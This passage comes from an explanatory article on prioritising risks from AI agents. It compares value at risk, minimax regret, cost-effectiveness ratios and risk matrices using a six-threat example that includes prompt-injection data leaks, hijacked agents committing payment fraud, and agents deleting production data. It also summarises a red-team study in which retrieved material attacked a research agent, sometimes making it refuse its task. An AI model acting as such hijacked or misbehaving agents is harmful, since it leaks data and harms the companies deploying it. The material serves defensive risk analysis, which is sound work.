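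The value at risk of combined threats can also exceed the sum of their separate values at risk. Suppose the company runs a second, independent group of linked agents with the same 0.8% yearly chance of a cascade. At the 99% level, each group has a value at risk of zero, so an analyst who lists them separately would see no risk. But there is a 1.6% chance that at least one group fails, so together they have a value at risk of $20 million. This cannot happen with expected shortfall.

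The other three threats happen more than once a year on average, so the company would have to add up the losses from each year's events, as in the simulations used for expected loss. Adding up losses can also change the ranking. Two $2 million leaks in one year cost more than one $3 million deletion, and if leaks are independent, a year with two leaks occurs about once in 214 years.

### Minimax regret

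Minimax regret ranks decisions instead of threats. The regret of a decision is the difference between what it ends up costing and what the best decision would have cost, given what actually happened:

regret(decision, outcome) = cost of the decision − lowest cost of any decision, for the same outcome

The minimax regret rule selects the decision whose largest possible regret is smallest. It needs no probabilities, but it does need an estimate of what each control can achieve.

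Suppose the company can buy only one of the six controls, one threat then causes its largest loss, and the matching control would cut that loss by the percentage given in the example. If the company buys the control against cascades, its regret is largest when a third-party tool is compromised. It then pays $10.15 million, including the price of the control, when the right control would have kept the cost to $5.1 million, so the regret is $5.05 million. With any other control, the regret if a cascade strikes is about $25 million, so the company should buy the control against cascades.

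But if that control reduced the damage from a cascade by 4% instead of 25%, the company should buy the control against compromised tools, whose largest regret would be $3.95 million. The largest possible loss is $100 million either way. A disaster that no control can affect causes no regret, since every decision would have led to the same loss.

### Average and maximum scores in a red-team test

Red-team testers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, face a similar choice when they summarize many attempts in one score. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues, 2025) reports both the average and the maximum. The researchers, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera AI, tested NVIDIA's AI-Q Research Assistant, an agent that follows a fixed series of steps to search the web and a user's documents and write a report.

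The team defined 22 threat scenarios. In eight, the user makes the harmful request, and in the other fourteen, the attack arrives in material the agent retrieves. The team ran 21 attacks five times each for every scenario, for 105 runs per scenario and 2,310 in all. Each run received a score from 0 to 1 for how far the attack succeeded. An LLM assigned many of the scores, and it agreed exactly with human graders on 76.8% of a sample of 99 reports.

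Attacks succeeded at least once in 19 of the 22 scenarios. A scenario in which the agent refuses to do its job is the clearest case of a low average with a high maximum. Two scenarios in which the agent fails to complete critical actions appear to follow the same pattern, since their category had a comparatively low average and attacks succeeded at least once in each. By contrast, users' requests for dangerous content scored about 0.6 on average. Ranking by the average therefore clearly separates dangerous content from refusal to work, whereas ranking by the maximum puts most of the 19 scenarios at or near the top of the scale and does little to order them.

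The maximum also depends on how many times the testers try, and with enough attempts almost any weakness reaches the maximum score. If runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in 105 runs is about 65% when 1% of runs succeed and about 96% when 3% do.

The worst case is still useful because real attackers can try repeatedly and will reuse whatever works. The average over a set of attacks chosen by testers therefore does not estimate how often a real attack will succeed. An attacker who can make a hundred attempts unnoticed needs only one success. For a threat without an attacker, such as a mistaken deletion, the share of runs that go wrong is more informative than the worst case, if the test resembles ordinary use.

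The choice of measure also affects whether a defense seems to work. Ghosh and colleagues added instructions to the agent's final step to stop it from including unrelated links and text. In the four scenarios they tested, the average score fell by about half, but the maximum stayed at 1. In a separate experiment with 2,200 attempts to obtain harmful content, a combination of defenses cut the success rate from 24% to 3.7%. About 80 attempts still succeeded, so a score based only on the worst result would show no improvement.

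None of these scores measures loss. The agent's tools could only search, which limited the damage it could do, and the researchers did not test tool misuse. A company would have to combine the scores with an estimate of what a successful attack would cost.

### Ruin

A company can recover from many losses over time, but not from one that puts it out of business. A 1% chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $1 million, even if the company could easily pay $1 million but would not survive losing $100 million.

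Suppose the company in the example fails if a single event costs more than its reserves of $15 million. Then only a cascade can ruin it. A cascade has a 0.8% chance of happening each year, so the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 21%. The compromised tool has a higher expected loss, but the company can survive it and rebuild its reserves. That difference is a strong reason to rank the cascade first.

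Trying to avoid ruin can also favor a threat with a smaller loss. If a company has $5 million in reserves, a $10 million tool compromise would ruin it just as a cascade would, and the compromise is three times as likely, with a 2.4% chance each year. Once the reserves are gone, the owners may care little whether the loss was $10 million or $100 million, although customers and creditors will. A company that wants to avoid ruin should therefore rank threats by the probability of a loss it could not survive. This requires estimating frequency, which the simplest worst-case rule was meant to avoid.

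### When the probabilities are unknown

Another argument for worst-case ranking is that nobody knows how often new kinds of failure will occur. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, the Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the UK's risk assessments in 2021 and advised that likelihood "should not be the main driver for prioritisation" because it is hard to assess with confidence across all risks. The Inquiry agreed that likelihood should count for less, since governments should plan for unlikely events too. The Academy also wanted decisions to reflect how well prepared the country was, so it was not proposing to rank risks by impact alone.

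In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman gave the argument about unknown probabilities a mathematical form. Experience mostly provides information about ordinary outcomes, so an analyst has few observations of extremes and must treat the spread of possible outcomes as uncertain. Allowing for that uncertainty makes extreme outcomes more probable than they would be if the analyst used only a best estimate of the spread.

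Weitzman combines this with the common economic assumption that an extra dollar of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. Under the functions he uses, its value grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. His "dismal theorem" states that the expected value of that extra dollar can then be infinite, unless the analyst sets a limit on how bad things can get. Even with more data, the answer remains very sensitive to that limit.

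Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, a critique of the theorem, shows with a simplified version when the result holds. Let c be consumption, and let utility and the probability density near zero consumption be

U(c) = c^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

f(c) ≈ c^k

where α is above 1 and measures aversion to risk, and a smaller k means that disasters are more probable. Expected utility is finite only if k + 2 is greater than α. With α = 2.5 and k = 1.5 it is finite, and with α = 3.5 and k = 1 it is infinite. Heavy tails alone are therefore not enough for the theorem. Nordhaus also examined falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, and found that severe declines were common but that their distribution was probably not heavy-tailed enough to produce an infinite result.

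Nordhaus's more basic objection is that the assumptions lead to absurd decisions. A society that followed them would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10^1,000,000. He also notes that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing can prevent the very worst outcomes, they may not affect which policy is best, however much they add to the expected loss.

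The infinite result does not apply to a single company, because its losses have a ceiling, but Weitzman's warning against treating small, imprecise probabilities as zero still does. Value at risk at the 99% level treats the cascade in the example this way. Nordhaus, who agrees that extreme events need careful attention, suggests checking whether such a cutoff matters by repeating the analysis with rarer and rarer events included. If the company ignores losses rarer than once in 100 years, the cascade's expected loss is zero. Including losses that occur at least once in 500 years raises it to $128,000, and including those that occur at least once in 1,000 years raises it to $288,000. It then stops changing, because the example contains nothing rarer. If the ranking in a real analysis kept changing, the choice of cutoff would be determining the result.

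Weitzman himself considers likelihood as well as the worst case when he ranks catastrophes. He considers climate change more urgent than a large asteroid impact, partly because he estimates that a climate catastrophe is about 10,000 times as likely over two centuries. He also lists "runaway computer systems" among about half a dozen dangers that might be comparable to extreme climate change.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives probability a larger role in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007). He argues that people who picture a vivid disaster tend to neglect how unlikely it is, and that precautions can have worst cases of their own. Weitzman also asks how the extreme risks of climate change compare with those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power or geoengineering. An agent that installs security patches poses the same problem on a smaller scale. Switching it off prevents it from starting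 a cascade, but may leave the company's servers open to attack for longer.

In an experiment reported in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) asked 1,426 people in the UK whether a local government should make a flood one category less likely or one category less severe, at the same cost. Participants preferred to reduce severity. This preference is not necessarily an error, because the categories ranked severity without showing how much harm separated them, so one step could have represented a very large difference.

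The Inquiry's advice to give likelihood less weight conflicts with Sunstein's concern, but each position is reasonable for different threats. A company with years of records on runaway spending has no reason to ignore how often it happens. For a cascade, the size of the loss may be the better guide, as long as the company knows it more reliably than the frequency.

### Imagining the worst

The largest possible loss is an estimate, and it depends on what the assessor thinks of and chooses to include. The UK's pandemic planning shows how far this can distort a ranking. In 2019, the government's reasonable worst case was 820,000 deaths for pandemic influenza and 200 for a new infectious disease other than influenza, the category Covid-19 later fell into.

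The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the health department had based the lower figure solely on the 2002–2003 outbreak of SARS, an earlier coronavirus disease. The department's expert advisers had called an outbreak of that kind likely but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond it. The Inquiry concluded that a coronavirus pandemic had been foreseeable and that leaving it out was a fundamental error.

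The influenza scenario left out countermeasures because their effect was hard to predict, while the scenario for other diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would control the outbreak. The difference between 820,000 deaths and 200 therefore reflected different assumptions about the government's response as well as different diseases. The rule required a worst case for every risk, but nobody had made the worst cases comparable.

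In *About this module*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommends that the UK's governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on one for each risk, and that they consider how an emergency could be prevented. Katharine Hammond, who led the secretariat responsible for the assessments from 2016 to 2020, told the Inquiry that using multiple pandemic scenarios would have taken more resources than the secretariat had. A company with one risk analyst could make the same objection, but adding a second scenario only for the threats near the top of the list would take much less work.

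Official worst cases have continued to change. The UK government now plans for an unknown "disease X" that could infect up to half the population. In 2026 it also raised water infrastructure failure to the highest impact category, after further analysis found that it would affect essential services much more than expected.

The six-threat example is just as sensitive. Its worst data leak costs $2 million. If an analyst imagines a leak that exposes every customer's records and costs $150 million, the data leak moves from fourth place to first, although nothing about the agent has changed. Payment limits restrict how far an analyst can raise the worst case for payment fraud, and the number of records the agent can reach does the same for a data leak. The loss from a cascade among agents with broad access may be limited only by the value of the whole company. The analyst should state whether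 each worst case assumes that such limits work, since an attacker who can change the payment limit can cause a much larger loss than one who cannot.

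## Weighting by how cheaply a threat can be reduced

A company that knows which threat is largest still has to decide what to buy. The largest threat may have no good control, while a smaller one has a cheap fix. Tractability weighting ranks threats by how much loss the company can remove per unit of money or effort:

ratio = expected loss removed per year / yearly cost of the control

In the six-threat example, a $5,000 control removes 90% of the losses from looping agents. That is $270,000 a year, or $54 for each dollar spent. The same calculation for every threat gives this order:

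| Rank | Threat | Expected loss removed | Yearly cost | Ratio | Rank by expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Runaway spending by a looping agent | $270,000 | $5,000 | 54 | 3 |
| 2 | Mistaken deletion of production data | $180,000 | $20,000 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | $91,200 | $15,000 | 6.1 | 6 |
| 4 | Compromised third-party tool | $168,000 | $100,000 | 1.7 | 2 |
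| 5 | Data leak through prompt injection | $156,000 | $200,000 | 0.78 | 1 |
| 6 | Cascading failure across linked agents | $72,000 | $150,000 | 0.48 | 4 |

This list shows where the next dollar should go, not which threat is worst. If a vendor cut the price of the cascade control from $150,000 to $10,000, cascading failure would rise from last place to third without becoming any more dangerous. A threat also drops down the list once the company has bought the control for it. After the company buys the control for looping agents, only $30,000 of the expected loss from them is left for a further control to remove.

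The cost of controls largely determines the order here. The largest expected loss is only 3.4 times the smallest, but the highest ratio is more than 100 times the lowest. The ratios for data leaks and cascades are below 1, so on average those two controls cost more than they save. (Tractability concerns how easily a company can defend itself. Exploitability, which some scoring systems rate, concerns how easily someone can attack.)

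Real priority lists also differ depending on whether they rank by importance or cost-effectiveness. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda for AI security, gives a separate top ten for each. The most cost-effective priorities are shared foundations such as assessment protocols and incident response practices, whereas many of the most important are among the hardest to carry out.

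### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose the company has $200,000 a year for controls. It works down a list from the top, buying each control it can still afford and skipping the rest.

| List | Controls bought, in order | Spent | Expected loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Data leak | $200,000 | $156,000 |
| Worst case | Cascade, deletion, payment fraud, runaway spending | $190,000 | $613,000 |
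| Ratio | Runaway spending, deletion, payment fraud, compromised tool | $140,000 | $709,000 |

The expected-loss list does badly because its first item uses up the whole budget. The worst-case list does much better, but mostly by luck. After paying for the cascade control, the company cannot afford the control for compromised tools, so it spends the rest on three cheap controls that account for $541,000 of the $613,000.

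The gap is unusually wide here because the example's numbers were chosen to make the rules disagree. *Evaluating and Improving Risk Formulas for Allocating Limited Budgets* (Cox, 2012) measured the gap between rules in simulations with many sets of random numbers. The conditions favored formulas such as probability × impact, which many commercial risk management products use, because the components were independent and no control affected another. Ranking by the size of the risk still sometimes achieved as little as 60% of the best possible risk reduction for the same money. Ranking by risk reduction per unit of cost achieved 98–100%, except with the smallest budgets, which cover very few risks.

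Small budgets are harder partly because a company must buy each control whole. With $125,000, the company in the example would follow the ratio list and buy the controls for runaway spending, deletion and payment fraud. It would then have $85,000 left, too little for the $100,000 control against compromised tools. It would remove $541,000. If it skipped payment fraud, it could afford the tool control and remove $618,000.

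The ratio also differs from subtracting costs from benefits. Pannell Discussions' *Ranking environmental projects 2* (2013) criticizes both that method and ignoring costs. Suppose one control costs $300,000 and prevents $600,000 in losses, while three others cost $100,000 each and prevent $300,000 each. The expensive control has the largest net benefit, at $300,000 compared with $200,000 for each of the others. But a company with $300,000 could buy all three cheaper controls and prevent $900,000 in losses.

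An analyst has to define the ratio the same way for every control. Špačková and Straub, engineers at the Technical University of Munich, show that inconsistent definitions can lead to poor choices, especially when several systems share a limited budget. For example, a control might cost $100,000 to buy and $50,000 in staff time, and prevent $300,000 in losses. Its ratio is 2 if the analyst counts staff time as a cost, but 2.5 if the analyst subtracts it from the benefit. A rival control with a ratio of 2.2 would rank above it under the first definition and below it under the second.

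### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out where money and work do the most good, uses a relative of this ratio to compare problems as different as malaria and factory farming. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt defined the three terms so that they could be multiplied:

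importance = good done / % of the problem solved

tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar. For data leaks in the example, suppose the company already spends $50,000 a year on prevention, and doubling that would remove 10% of the remaining $390,000 expected loss. Removing one percentage point of that loss is worth $3,900. A 1% increase in spending removes 0.1 percentage points, and an extra dollar increases spending by 0.002%. The product is 3,900 × 0.1 × 0.002 = $0.78 per dollar, the same as the ratio for the data leak control.

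Neglectedness matters because returns usually diminish. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, explains that people take the best opportunities first, so an extra dollar tends to achieve less where others have already spent a lot. The organization scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times as much, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the underlying quantities. This isn't true of ratings from 1 to 5 that show only order.

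How an analyst defines a problem can distort the ranking. Malaria will look more pressing than global health as a whole because it is one of the most promising parts of global health to work on. Similarly, an analyst could move a threat up the list by describing only the part that is easiest to fix. Low spending can also be misleading. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only if others have neglected the problem for bad reasons, and a company may be spending little on a threat because it has already found that nothing works.

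The three-part version is less useful when costs do not depend on earlier spending. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* gives the example of a large pile of trash in a backyard. Removing each load costs about the same, so the relevant figure is the share of the problem that each dollar solves. A company buying a known control at a known price can likewise calculate this ratio directly. The three-part version is more helpful for open-ended work, such as research on a threat with no established control.

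### Controls that reduce several threats

Each control so far affects one threat, but many real measures affect several. Suppose the company could spend $120,000 a year to narrow its agents' permissions, and that this would remove 30% of the losses from data leaks, compromised tools, payment fraud and cascades, or about $338,000 a year in total.

An analyst who looked for the best control for each threat separately might never choose this one. Its largest effect is on data leaks, where it removes $117,000, slightly less than its price. It looks worthwhile only when the analyst adds up its effects on all four threats.

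If the company buys it along with the controls for runaway spending, deletion and payment fraud, it removes $852,000 in losses a year for $160,000, within the $200,000 budget. The reduction is $143,000 larger than with the ratio list. The total is slightly less than the sum of the controls' separate effects because two of them reduce payment fraud. Narrower permissions remove 30% of fraud losses, and the fraud control then removes 80% of the remaining 70%, for a combined reduction of 86%.

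The value of a control therefore depends on what else the company buys. The control against compromised tools removes $168,000 on its own, but only $118,000 once the company has narrowed its agents' permissions. The company should compare sets of controls rather than individual controls. The seven controls in the example form only 128 possible sets, few enough to check in a spreadsheet.

The best set of controls can also change abruptly with the budget. With $140,000, the company does best with the four controls from the ratio list. With $5,000 more, it does best by replacing two of them, those for payment fraud and compromised tools, with narrower permissions, which removes $788,000 of loss instead of $709,000. A list with a cutoff line cannot produce both sets, because moving the line down only adds items.

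In *My Approach to Research*, Morton quotes a 2006 paper on defending infrastructure in which Brown and colleagues make the same criticism of priority lists, pointing out that the best set of *n* + 1 actions may have nothing in common with the best set of *n*. Morton also gives an example of why organizations still want lists. At the South Texas Project, a nuclear power plant, the risk management department selects about 50 of 600 possible projects each year, and the funding cutoff can move during the year. A ranked list lets managers adjust without repeating the analysis.

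Cox (2009) argues in *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* that scoring threats or controls one at a time cannot in general produce the best set of controls. His argument concerns controls whose effects are uncertain and correlated, so that they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, suppose a company can afford two of three equally priced controls. Controls A and B each have a 50% chance of removing $200,000 of losses, and control C has a 50% chance of removing $190,000. A and B depend on the same new filter for hidden instructions, so either both work or neither does. Whether C works is independent of whether they do.

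If the company went by the separate scores, it would buy A and B and have a 50% chance of removing nothing. Buying A and C instead lowers that chance to 25% and reduces the average reduction only from $200,000 to $195,000, so a company that wants to avoid a very bad year could reasonably prefer A and C. If B had its own independent filter, A and B would be the better pair, with the same 25% chance of removing nothing and a higher average reduction. B's price, chance of success and benefit are the same in both cases, so no score based only on those figures can lead to the right choice in both.

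Cox recommends portfolio optimization, which means comparing combinations of controls and accounting for correlations, much as an investor avoids holding only shares that fall together. He finds that scoring systems in homeland security, information system vulnerability rating and business risk management leave this out. Correlation alone makes no difference to a company that cares only about average losses, because averages add up whether or not the controls are independent, but overlap like that in the permissions example matters even to that company.

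### Cheap fixes and grave threats

A common objection to tractability weighting is that easy problems will crowd out serious ones. Oregon ran into this when deciding which treatments to cover under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services* (Perry and Hotze, 2011) reports that the state's first list, in 1990, ranked about 2,000 procedures by a cost-benefit method and might have covered tooth caps but not emergency surgery for appendicitis. The commission in charge then moved some treatments "by hand", using its own judgment.

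The ratio list in the six-threat example has a similar weakness, because it leaves the company's exposure to cascades unchanged. Inexpensive measures may also leave a lot of risk. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 AI risks both with no new effort and with pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Even with those efforts, the experts put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 10% for five of the risks, including dangerous capabilities and weapons and cyberattacks.

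One reply is that cheap fixes use little of the budget. The top three controls on the ratio list together cost $40,000, a fifth of the budget, and the company does not have to buy them again each time it revises the list. This reply is weaker if staff time is scarcer than money, since a team can easily spend a year on small fixes.

The company could also rank controls by how much each dollar reduces the chance of a cascade, since with reserves of $15 million only a cascade can ruin it. If the cascade control works by making cascades rarer, it cuts that chance from 0.8% a year to 0.6% for $150,000. Narrower permissions, the shared control, would cut it to 0.56% for $120,000, so they are the better choice by this measure as well.

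If a company cannot narrow permissions, the worst-case list reduces cascade losses by 25% compared with the ratio list, but it removes $96,000 less in total expected loss and costs $50,000 more. A company that could not survive a cascade might accept that.

### How far to trust the estimates

Estimates of what a control will achieve are often guesses. 80,000 Hours considers solvability the hardest of its three factors to score because it requires predicting the future. A ranking can depend heavily on which estimates are used. *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) compared the state's lists with two sets of cost-effectiveness figures. The 1990 list had a correlation of 0.99 with Oregon's own figures but −0.08 with estimates from published economic studies, where 1 means two rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

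Poor data may therefore explain some of the 1990 list's strange results better than the principle of ranking by cost-effectiveness does. The lists for 1991 to 1993 were almost unrelated to Oregon's own figures but matched the published estimates somewhat better, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.39. Tengs and colleagues report that the 1993 list relied mainly on improvement in five-year survival and on human judgment. The commissioners' judgment may have corrected some errors in the state's data, although the published estimates were surely imperfect too.

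An analyst can check how wrong an estimate would have to be to change a decision. The control against runaway spending would still rank first unless it were less than a sixth as effective as the company thinks. The company can also test this control within a few months, because looping incidents occur about once a week.

The frequency of cascades is much less certain. If cascades were ten times as common as assumed, the ratio for their control would rise from 0.48 to 4.8. That would move it to fourth, ahead of the control against compromised tools, but leave the top three unchanged. A much smaller error in the same estimate would put cascading failure first in the expected-loss ranking. The ratio ranking depends on more guesses, but in this example its top places are less sensitive to the least certain one.

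### Paying for research

A threat may also be hard to reduce only because it has received too little work. Ranking threats by today's controls would then keep money away from research that could produce better ones. 80,000 Hours partly agrees, arguing that work on a neglected problem has extra value because it may show the problem is easier to solve than people thought.

The answer also depends on how much time and money an analyst assumes. *Expert Survey* (2025) surveyed 53 experts on 105 areas of AI research and ranked the areas by importance × tractability. Eight areas were highly important but not tractable with $10 million over two years. They might be much more tractable with ten years or $1 billion. Research on interactions among multiple agents ranked highly even with tractability included, so a threat like cascading failure may be worth researching before a good control for it exists.

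The company can treat research as another purchase, with a chance of success and a later benefit. Suppose a $60,000 study has a 20% chance of finding a way to remove 75% of cascade losses for $50,000 a year. If it succeeds, the company saves $216,000 a year in expected losses, or $166,000 after paying for the control. At a 20% chance of success, the study is worth an expected $33,200 for each year of use. That is less than the study costs, so a company that ranked purchases only by next year's savings would reject it. Over five years, however, the expected return is $166,000, almost three times the study's cost.

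### How developers rank the risks of their agents

Agent developers do not necessarily put the easiest problems first. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM, all of whom had worked on reducing risks in agents with human users. The developers rated how relevant various risks were to their own product. For each developer, the researchers then randomly picked five of the risks rated relevant and asked the developer to rank them by importance and explain the order.

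Most of the reasons concerned consequences for the product. Fourteen developers considered whether a risk would make the agent perform its task badly, 13 whether it would discourage users, 12 how serious a failure would be once the agent was in use, and 11 whether it could break regulations. Nine considered clients' concerns or current business goals. One of these nine gave low priority to the risk of an agent exploiting users' trust because it was too far ahead on the product's roadmap.

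Developers ranked risks lower when they were confident in their existing systems. Fourteen considered how robust their models, tools and architecture were. One worried less about an agent making faulty tool calls because the team had already adopted a method to prevent them.

Nine developers also considered how hard a risk would be to reduce, but this affected their rankings in the opposite direction from tractability weighting. They tended to rank a risk higher when they did not fully understand how to fix it, and lower when the fix looked simple. One ranked leaks of proprietary data high because an agent can leak information in many unpredictable ways. The researchers asked which risks were most important, not which to work on next, so a developer may reasonably rank a problem lower if it can be fixed quickly.

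Effort and trade-offs mattered more when the developers discussed implementing controls. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering effort required, 10 mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. Twelve described a conflict between controls and the agent's performance, since restricting its tools or data also makes it less useful. One said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is."

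The cost of a control should include that loss of usefulness. In the six-threat example, narrowing permissions costs $120,000 and removes about $311,000 a year on top of what the other three controls remove. If it also prevented more than about $191,000 worth of useful agent work a year, it would no longer pay for itself.

The interviews also suggest that the correlations Cox describes may be common among agent controls. Many of the controls the developers used, such as agents that check other agents' work, depend on LLMs, and two checks built on the same model could easily miss the same attack. Seventeen developers worried that controls would behave inconsistently.

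The study covers one company and relies on what developers reported about their own decisions. These developers all had prior experience with agent risks, so they may be more aware of those risks than most developers. The counts measure how many people mentioned a reason, not how far it moved a risk in the ranking.

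## Sorting threats into a risk matrix

The rules so far need yearly frequencies and dollar losses, and many companies have neither for their agents. A risk matrix needs only categories of likelihood and severity. It is a grid with one axis for each, and every cell has a priority such as "high" or "low". An analyst chooses the two categories for each threat, then reads the priority from the matching cell.

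### A matrix for AI agents

MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide for scoring the threats that an analyst finds with the seven-layer MAESTRO method, has four categories on each axis:

| | Unlikely | Possible | Likely | Very likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical severity | High | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| High severity | Medium | High | Critical | Critical |
| Medium severity | Low | Medium | High | High |
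| Low severity | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

Each priority has a deadline. A critical threat blocks deployment until the team has dealt with it. A high one needs work within one or two development cycles, and a medium one within the quarter. A low one can wait for the next review.

The guide defines the categories in words. Critical severity covers events such as a full system takeover or a large data breach, and medium severity covers limited data exposure or a minor financial impact. Likelihood mostly describes how hard an attack would be. An unlikely threat needs a sophisticated attacker and several failed controls at once, while almost anyone could exploit a very likely one. These likelihood definitions suit payment fraud through a hijacked agent, but not a looping agent. A looping agent overspends about once a week without any attacker, so the analyst has to decide what "very likely"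 means for such a threat.

To allow for existing controls, the guide turns the four priorities into the numbers 1 to 4 and multiplies:

effective risk = risk level × (1 − implementation status)

Implementation status is 0 with no control, 0.5 with a partial one and 1 with a complete one. A critical threat with a partial control scores 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2, lower than an untreated high threat at 3. But the codes 1 to 4 only rank the severity levels. With the codes 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, the critical threat would score 500 and the high threat 100. A complete control brings any threat to zero, although, according to the guide, some risk may remain if the control rests on assumptions that later prove false.

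### The six threats on a grid

To place the six example threats on a matrix, the company needs categories with numerical limits. Suppose it uses five on each axis, with tenfold steps:

| Category | Events per year | Average loss per event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.01 | Below $10,000 |
| 2 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.1 to 1 | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 4 | 1 to 10 | $1 million to $10 million |
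| 5 | Above 10 | Above $10 million |

Many organizations then multiply the two category numbers. The HSC Business Services Organisation (2026), a health body in Northern Ireland, has a 5 × 5 grid of this type, in which scores of 1–3 are low, 4–6 moderate, 8–12 high and 15–25 extreme. The six threats get these scores:

| Threat | Likelihood | Severity | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
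| Data leak through prompt injection | 4 | 3 | 12 | $390,000 |
| Compromised third-party tool | 3 | 4 | 12 | $336,000 |
| Mistaken deletion of production data | 3 | 3 | 9 | $240,000 |
| Payment fraud through a hijacked agent | 4 | 2 | 8 | $114,000 |
| Runaway spending by a looping agent | 5 | 1 | 5 | $300,000 |
| Cascading failure across linked agents | 1 | 5 | 5 | $288,000 |

On the Northern Irish scale, the first four threats are high and the last two moderate. The top two are the same as in the expected-loss ranking, but payment fraud, which has the smallest expected loss, outranks two threats whose expected losses are more than twice as large. The matrix puts nine of the 15 pairs of threats in the same order as expected loss, reverses four and leaves two tied.

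The reversals come from multiplying the category numbers. Each category covers values about ten times as large as the one below, so moving a threat up one step in likelihood and down one in severity leaves its expected loss roughly the same. The category pairs 5 and 1, 4 and 2, 3 and 3, 2 and 4, and 1 and 5 therefore all represent similar expected losses, but their products are 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5. When expected losses are similar, multiplication gives threats in the middle of the grid higher scores than very frequent or very severe ones, such as runaway spending and cascades.

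Small changes near a boundary also have large effects. If the average payment fraud cost $105,000 instead of $95,000, its severity category would rise from 2 to 3 and its score from 8 to 12. Payment fraud would then tie for the highest score, although its expected loss of $126,000 would still be the smallest of the six threats.

### Where grids lose information

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found mathematically that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%.

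A grid with two categories on each axis shows why the share is small. Likelihood and severity both run from 0 to 1, with the boundary at 0.5. Threats above 0.5 on both axes are high, those above it on one axis are medium, and the rest are low. The product of likelihood and severity is above 0.25 for high threats and at most 0.25 for low threats, so a high threat is always riskier than a low one. Medium threats can have any product from 0 to 0.5, which overlaps with both other groups. If threats are spread evenly over the grid, only one random pair in eight consists of a high threat and a low one. Three pairs in eight have the same label, so the matrix does not order them. In the remaining half, only one threat is medium, and the matrix may order the pair wrongly.

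A risk matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (JPT, 2014), an article from the oil and gas industry, describes a matrix whose top category starts at $20 million, so a $20 million loss falls in the same category as a $50 billion loss on the scale of BP's Macondo blowout. In the six-threat example, raising the cost of the worst cascades from $100 million to $300 million moves cascading failure to first place by expected loss, but its matrix score stays at 5.

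A matrix can also give the smaller risk the higher rating. In the two-by-two grid, a threat with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.1 is rated medium, and its product is 0.09. A threat with 0.45 for both is rated low, but its product is 0.2025. No choice of boundaries can prevent all such errors, because points with equal products lie on a curve and cell edges are straight.

In *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, Krisper (2021) retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks rated under a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills 10 pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. The small leak has negligible severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the large one is rated high. But the small leak spills 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

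Cox also criticizes how organizations assign the severity category when a threat can cause losses of very different sizes. An ordinary $50,000 payment fraud is in category 2, but a $500,000 one is in category 3, so two careful analysts could give payment fraud scores of 8 and 12 while agreeing on all the facts. An organization can prevent this by specifying which loss to use, such as the average or a reasonable worst case.

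### Cox's rules for coloring the cells

Matrices usually show the highest priority in red and the lowest in green. Cox worked out what coloring a matrix needs to get at least these extremes right. The Eight to Late blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his reasoning, which starts from three conditions.

Weak consistency requires every threat in a red cell to have a larger product than every threat in a green cell, so red and green cells cannot share an edge. If they did, the curve of points with the same product as the edge's midpoint would slope downward through both cells, leaving part of the green cell above it and part of the red cell below it. Some green threats would then have larger products than some red ones.

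For a similar reason, no cell in the lowest likelihood or severity category can be red. Those categories start at zero, so a red cell there would include threats with almost no risk, less than some threats in the green corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colors.

Under the second condition, betweenness, a threat that gradually becomes both more likely and more severe must pass through an intermediate color between green and red. The third, consistent coloring, requires cells that cover similar extremes of risk to have the same color. Roughly, a cell should be red if its products reach the level of other red cells and never fall as low as those in green cells, and the reverse holds for green.

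From these conditions Cox proved that every cell in the lowest likelihood or severity category must be green, and that no cell in the second-lowest category of either can be red. With three colors, a 4 × 4 matrix can then look only like this:

| Severity | Lowest likelihood | Second | Third | Highest likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
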